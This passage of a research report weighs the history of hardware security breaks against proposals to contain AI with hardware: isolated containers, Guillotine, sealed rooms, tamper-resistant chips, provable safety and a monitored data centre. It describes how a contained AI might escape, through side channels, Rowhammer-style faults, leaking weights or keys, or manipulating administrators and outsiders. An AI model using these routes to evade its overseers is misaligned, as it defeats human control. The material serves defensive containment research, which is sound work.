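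## What the record implies for claims that hardware can contain AI

A containment claim is a claim that hardware can limit what an AI system sends, receives or does. Some involve hardware that must confine an AI even if it tries to escape. Others involve AI chips whose owner, a company or a government, has promised not to use them in certain ways. Which past breaks are relevant depends on what is guaranteed, who the attacker is, what the attacker can access and how much leakage the design tolerates.

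### Boxes for a possibly dangerous AI

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) ask how to test an AI whose abilities and aims nobody yet understands. Testing is the main way to learn whether such a system is dangerous, but the test itself may not be safe. They imagine an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers to get the highest score it can. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code on the console. An AI that did the same might go on to exploit the underlying computer, without any malice, because each escape had raised its score.

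One proposal for AI containment calls for a container that blocks unintended channels, protects the test logs, restores the hardware after each test and prevents simultaneous experiments from exchanging information. It treats an air gap as insufficient because an air gap does not protect the test data or the hardware. It also lists radio emissions and Rowhammer as weaknesses, and recommends several layers of defence so that one flaw would not be enough for an escape.

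The closest precedent for containing an AI is a cloud server that runs a stranger's program. The attacker can only run software, yet Spectre, Rowhammer and their successors have repeatedly defeated the separation between programs. This record is evidence against relying on ordinary processors to contain an AI. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists communication across isolated tasks among the things the company's agents found when testing its containment.

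*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes redesigning the hardware so that the AI and the software supervising it run on separate processor cores. The AI's cores would have their own caches and memory, and no wiring to the supervising cores' memory. To use a network or storage device, the AI would have to leave a request for the supervising cores to inspect.

This removes many side channels by design. Spectre depends on one program leaving traces in hardware that another program also uses, and cores that share no cache cannot leak data through one. That seems a much better basis for a guarantee than defences such as eIBRS, which were meant to keep programs apart on shared hardware. But the design still depends on its own chips working correctly. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof for the supervising software and cite seL4 as a model, so they also rely on seL4's assumption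 about hardware, which Rowhammer violates.

The three strictest of Guillotine's six isolation levels use physical fail-safes, starting with cutting the power and disconnecting the cables. The most extreme level destroys the installation with fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. Five of seven administrators must agree to loosen the restrictions, but only three need to agree to tighten them, so an AI that manipulated four administrators still could not get itself released. The fail-safes help only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem, and they cannot retrieve information that has already left the system.

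Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a sealed room to remove an AI's incentive to seek power in the outside world. Their AI is designed to maximise only its reward in the current session, which ends when the human operator opens the door. By the time the AI could affect the outside world, it would already have received all the reward it was working for. The argument requires that the operator cannot send information out during a session.

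The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a layer of concrete, another near-vacuum and more concrete with a metal shield against radio waves. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole set-up. The paper puts the operator's risk well below a coal miner's.

Cohen and colleagues assume that information can cross space only as matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves, and they consider each. They also discuss neutrinos. A person could in theory signal by blocking them, but a typical body blocks only one every few years. The hardest problem is the solid support under the inner box, because it can carry vibrations. They sketch a solution without working it out, and they claim only to limit the leak to a chosen number of bits.

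Shielded rooms in embassies are the closest precedent for containing AI with hardware. Their known failures mostly involved people and construction, which is encouraging, but outsiders have hardly tested these rooms. Most past leaks came from computers, while the detailed analysis of the sealed room also covers signals from the operator.

### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that could prove to outsiders how their owner has used them. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip together with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. This processor could, for example, sign a statement that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the developer trained it. It could also enforce rules, such as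 blocking large computations that lack a valid licence. The enclosures would have to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The attacker here owns the chip and can study it in a laboratory for years. The relevant precedents are therefore pay-television cards and TEEs. Pirates eventually paid laboratories to reconstruct whole card chips, and researchers have repeatedly forged the signed statements that TEEs produce. The IBM 4758 is a more hopeful precedent. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four devices on sale with the highest US rating for tamper resistance, from IBM and one other company, and know of no public break. They still conclude that states can likely compromise the best enclosures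 available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

That cost may matter more than whether a break is possible. Someone stealing a secret model may need to compromise only one device, but a state evading a licensing rule may need to compromise thousands or millions. If tampering cost $20,000 a chip, 10,000 chips would cost $200 million and involve many people who might talk. This reasoning only works if a secret extracted from one chip is useless on the others. Pay-television cards often shared a key, and the original SGX scheme hid which processor had signed a statement, so in both cases a single break did widespread damage.

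Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. Bell's modified cipher mixer overheated in the 1940s because its engineers had almost sealed it in, and a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Hardware also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Throwing away a sealed enclosure after a fault is expensive, but letting technicians open it for repairs means that someone could disguise tampering as maintenance.

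The enclosures would also have to last. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the feature built in would displace older ones at the leading edge of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. The broken guarantees in the previous section lasted a median of five years. A design might therefore face its first serious break at about the time it became widespread, although that median includes only guarantees that failed.

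The record offers much more support for using hardware to verify past behaviour than for using it to bind a state that may openly abandon a treaty. Verification requires less protection, and an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough, because the owner wants to avoid being caught. A state that openly abandons the treaty no longer has that incentive, so the chip has to disable itself before anyone can remove the controls.

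Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim in *Provably safe systems*. They want hardware mathematically proven to obey its rules, such as a graphics processor that runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. They write that these guarantees would be like "immutable laws of physics" for the software.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only mathematical proof can guarantee that an AI is safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. But the theorem applies to the formal description of a device, and the real device may behave differently.

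Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge in their list of open problems that engineers would have to limit the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation. Rowhammer exploits such an error, because the usual description of memory leaves out electric charge. They also call for proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Their paper describes Intel's SGX as an example of existing secure hardware, although researchers had been breaking SGX since 2018.

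### A data centre under inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a more limited claim in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The post describes a hypothetical international agreement under which one party owns a data centre and another monitors its optical cables to check what happens there. This works only if nearly all the data passes through those cables, so the inspectors need to know how much the owner could send by other routes.

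The owner may be a state that hides equipment inside its servers, but MIRI assumes it is a "covert adversary", which cheats only where it sees little risk of detection. The inspectors need to catch it only once, unlike ordinary defenders, who must stop every attack. They can also tolerate a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic.

The defences rely on a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. It gives the maximum rate of a channel in bits per second as

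*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* the strength of the signal and *N* the strength of the noise. To hold a channel one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal, a difference of 62 decibels. Some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, though an enclosure for AI servers would need openings for air, power and cables.

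MIRI would combine enclosures and filters with artificial noise, sensors and surprise inspections. Cooling water would fall through open air inside a transparent tank, so that no continuous column of water could carry sound or current out. The parts for a group of eight server racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' value of about $32 million. This estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

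TEMPEST is the obvious precedent for MIRI's design. In the 1940s Bell recommended shielding, filtering and masking, which are still central to that design. The methods were physically sound, but it still took 14 years to produce a reasonably well-protected cipher machine. MIRI's task is easier in one important respect, because its design can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second, which would have been disastrous for a cipher machine. MIRI's post, based on three weeks of research, recommends that governments build a prototype and have skilled attackers test it before they trust the design.

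| Claim | Attacker | What the attacker can touch | Leakage tolerated | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test container blocks unintended contact | The AI | The software it runs on | No figure given | Spectre and Rowhammer on shared servers |
| Guillotine keeps an AI under supervision | The AI, perhaps with a technician it has deceived | Its own cores and memory | No figure given | Processor flaws, seL4 |
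| A sealed room keeps the operator's signals in | The operator | The inside of a glass box | A chosen number of bits | Shielded rooms |
| Tamper-resistant chips enforce rules | The owner, possibly a state | The whole device, for years | Some broken devices, but no shared secrets | Pay-television cards, TEEs, the IBM 4758 |
| Provably compliant hardware obeys its specification | Any person or AI | Anything physics allows | None | Proofs whose physical assumptions failed |
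| Monitors see nearly all of a data centre's traffic | A state that fears detection | The building, between inspections | A few kilobits a second | TEMPEST |

Of these claims, the record gives the most support to the one about the monitored data centre and the least to the one about provably compliant hardware. The data centre claim is better supported because the data centre tolerates some leakage and its attacker has to stay hidden.

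### Whether the channels can all be listed

MIRI says that the number of independent physical channels is "finite and can be covered comprehensively", but acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites challenges. It lists electromagnetic signals through air or optical fibre, sound through air, solids or cooling water, electrical signals through power lines or cooling water, and physical access. It excludes magnetic, thermal, radioactive and gravitational signals as too slow to matter at the tolerated rate.

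The nine new classes of attack from the previous section offer a rough test of claims that hardware can contain AI. We can sort them by what would carry each attack's information into or out of a building.

| New class | Carrier | On MIRI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Timing of messages on the monitored cables | Yes |
| Induced faults | None, because the error occurs inside a chip | No |
| Power use | Power line | Yes |
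| Keyboard sounds | Sound through air | Yes |
| Memory that outlasts its power | A person who removes the memory | Yes |
| Rowhammer | None, because the error occurs inside a chip | No |
| Speculative execution | None, because the leak stays inside a processor | No |
| Light into microphones | Light | Yes |
| Frequency scaling | Timing of messages on the monitored cables | Yes |

All six classes that have a carrier are on the list. Cohen and colleagues' four carriers also largely match it, since a signal in a power cable is an electromagnetic wave that the wire guides. There are few ways in ordinary physics to send information over a distance, so the list is plausibly nearly complete.

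However, the test is weaker than it looks. MIRI compiled its list in 2026, when all nine classes were public, so it was unlikely to leave any out. Six cases are also too few to rule out a high rate of unlisted carriers. Even if 39 percent of all such classes used one, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of the six did.

None of the six surprises involved an unknown carrier. People knew about sound, light and power lines, but not how data could get onto them or how one kind of signal could turn into another. Frequency scaling turned differences in power into differences in timing, and microphones turned light into a signal that devices treated as sound. A list of carriers can therefore be complete even if nobody could list all the ways of using them.

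The record is a reason to prefer defences that block a whole carrier. A metal wall weakens a radio signal regardless of what produced it, whereas a sensor tuned to known signals may miss a new one. The monitored cables are the hardest to protect because they have to stay open, so inspectors must control the timing and form of the traffic as well as its content.

### Errors inside the machine

Induced faults, Rowhammer and speculative execution break security inside a machine, so a list of ways out of a building doesn't cover them. They matter relatively little for MIRI's claim, because the inspectors already distrust the owner's computers. The inspectors do need their own monitors to work correctly, but MIRI treats that as a separate problem and expects it to be tractable.

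The important boundary for an AI in a container may lie within the computer, because a perfectly shielded building would not stop the AI from tampering with the software that supervises it. Error correction recently failed against Rowhammer on NVIDIA workstation cards, which matters here because AI systems run mostly on graphics processors. Tamper-resistant chips have a similar weakness, because their owner can try to cause errors in the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne therefore include protection against voltage disturbances among the processor's requirements.

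Information can also leak in. An online post called *Side Channels*, unrelated to Anderson's chapter, argues that developers can prevent this even though outward leaks are almost inevitable. If a program has no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and the computer executes it correctly, the same inputs always produce the same result. The AI can then learn only what its inputs contain. For example, developers could train it on data chosen to exclude virology and be confident that it knew nothing about the subject.

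The post considers whether memory errors might reveal something about the outside world. Large computers suffer between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours. That implies at most about 0.06 faults over the whole training run. This calculation covers accidental errors, but Rowhammer errors depend on what a program does. Replies to the post mentioned Rowhammer, Spectre and undiscovered effects. The author answered that Spectre needs a source of unpredictable timing, which the design removes. The argument seems right for hardware that computes correctly, but that assumption failed for the Java virtual machine.

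### What five kilobits a second allows

MIRI illustrates its tolerance for leaks with a model of 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, each stored in 8 bits. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking the model would take

70,000,000,000 × 8 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds

or about three and a half years. By then the model would probably be obsolete. A 256-bit key would take 256 / 5,000 seconds, about a twentieth of a second.

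| What leaks | Size | Time at 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| A page of text | 24,000 bits | 5 seconds |
| A small program | 8 million bits | 27 minutes |
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 560 billion bits | 3.5 years |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion bits | 51 years |

How strict a data-rate limit must be depends on what it is meant to prevent. A limit of 5 kilobits a second would largely prevent the theft of a large model, and MIRI considers such rates useless for the usual way of training one model across several sites. But it would still let through about 100 words of plain text a second, so stopping an AI from sending instructions or persuasive messages to people outside requires a far lower limit. Tamper-resistant chips cannot tolerate even a very slow leak of their signing keys.

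The slow channels that MIRI sets aside show the same contrast. MIRI cites an experiment in which a magnetic signal passed through a metal cage at 40 bits a second. At that rate, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 400 years, but leaking the key would take 6.4 seconds.

An agreement would also have to set the limit for the whole facility rather than for each enclosure. If a facility had 100 enclosures and each leaked 5 kilobits a second, the total would be 500 kilobits a second and the model could leak in about 13 days.

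### The dispute over unknown channels

Supporters of containment point out that physical limits apply to every attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. An AI cannot exceed the Shannon–Hartley limit or send a signal without energy. Cohen and colleagues limit what their operator can send partly by limiting the energy a human body can produce. The record partly supports this side, since none of the nine classes relied on physics that was new to science.

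A sceptic can reply that an effect can be proved impossible only under a particular model of physics. In theory, an AI that understood physics better than we do might find an exception. The record suggests a more ordinary danger, that people will put the wrong numbers into the right formula. Timing and power analysis surprised people mainly because they had expected the leaks to be too small to matter.

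A safety margin protects against errors in engineers' estimates. Suppose a signal starts out as strong as the noise, weakening it by 62 decibels would be enough, and the enclosure weakens it by 100. The engineers could then have underestimated the signal's power by a factor of about 6,000 without exceeding the limit. But a margin against radio leaks doesn't protect against a carrier they overlooked, such as the sound that escaped through the ventilation panels of shielded enclosures.

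Layers help if they fail independently. If three such layers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 2 percent chance that one unexpected effect defeats all of them, the total risk is about 2.1 percent, and adding a fourth layer vulnerable to the same effect would hardly reduce it. Babcock and colleagues recommend overlapping techniques, and these would help more if they relied on different physical principles.

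Detection works best against slow leaks. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each month of noticing a hidden transmission, they would have about an 88 percent chance of noticing it during the three and a half years needed to leak the model in MIRI's example. A key would leak almost at once, which would leave them little time to notice. Even the slow leak would be caught only if the inspectors' methods could detect the effect at all.

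MIRI gives a similar formula for random inspections. If a fraction *p* of devices contains hidden equipment and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one device in ten has been altered, inspecting ten gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered device. The formula assumes that an inspection always finds hidden equipment, but about 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's library. If an inspection finds hidden equipment only half the time, the chance falls to 40 percent. MIRI's author is unsure whether the inspector or the attacker has the advantage when inspectors take equipment apart, but thinks this uncertainty would itself deter a state that must avoid being caught.

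A signal is useful only if something outside responds to it. A cheating state can install its own receiver, but a contained AI may have no accomplice to do so. This is a good reason to worry less about exotic signals from an AI in a remote building. It is a weaker reason when the AI talks to people every day, since it might persuade one of them to help. Mickens and colleagues consider this risk and recommend checking that nobody has added new hardware at the AI's request.

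### Where human base rates stop applying

The historical rates are most informative when future attackers resemble past ones. They apply fairly well to tamper-resistant chips and monitored data centres, because researchers, criminals and states have attacked similar devices for decades. Even there, the published record may understate the risk. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state which openly broke a treaty might assign thousands of experts to defeating the hardware's protections, many times more than have worked on any published attack in this report.

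The record is a much worse fit for an AI that attacks its own container. An AI that can only run software is exposed to the same four of the nine classes as an ordinary cloud server. Four classes in 41 years implies about a 62 percent chance of another such class within ten years, with a range of 23 to 92 percent. But this is the chance that people somewhere will discover and publish a new class. A test of an AI may last a week, and the risk during that week depends mainly on how fast the AI itself can search.

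At the historical rate, the chance of a new class in any given week is about 0.2 percent. The following figures show how that changes if the AI searches faster than all published researchers combined:

| AI's speed compared with all published research | Chance of a new class in one week |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.2% |
| 10 times faster | 2% |
| 100 times faster | 17% |
| 1,000 times faster | 85% |

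The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed speed, and nobody knows which row applies, so the historical rate is of very little use for estimating this risk. The calculation also leaves out variants of known attacks, which have been much more common than new classes and would probably be easier for an AI to find.

There are also reasons to think the faster rows are too pessimistic. Thinking faster does not make a memory chip respond faster, and an AI without laboratory equipment can learn about the hardware only through the programs it runs. The calculation also assumes there is always another effect to find, but a simple machine with few shared parts may have none that the AI can use. Finally, a container's builders can first search it for such effects with an equally capable AI, and give that AI instruments and design documents that the contained one lacks.
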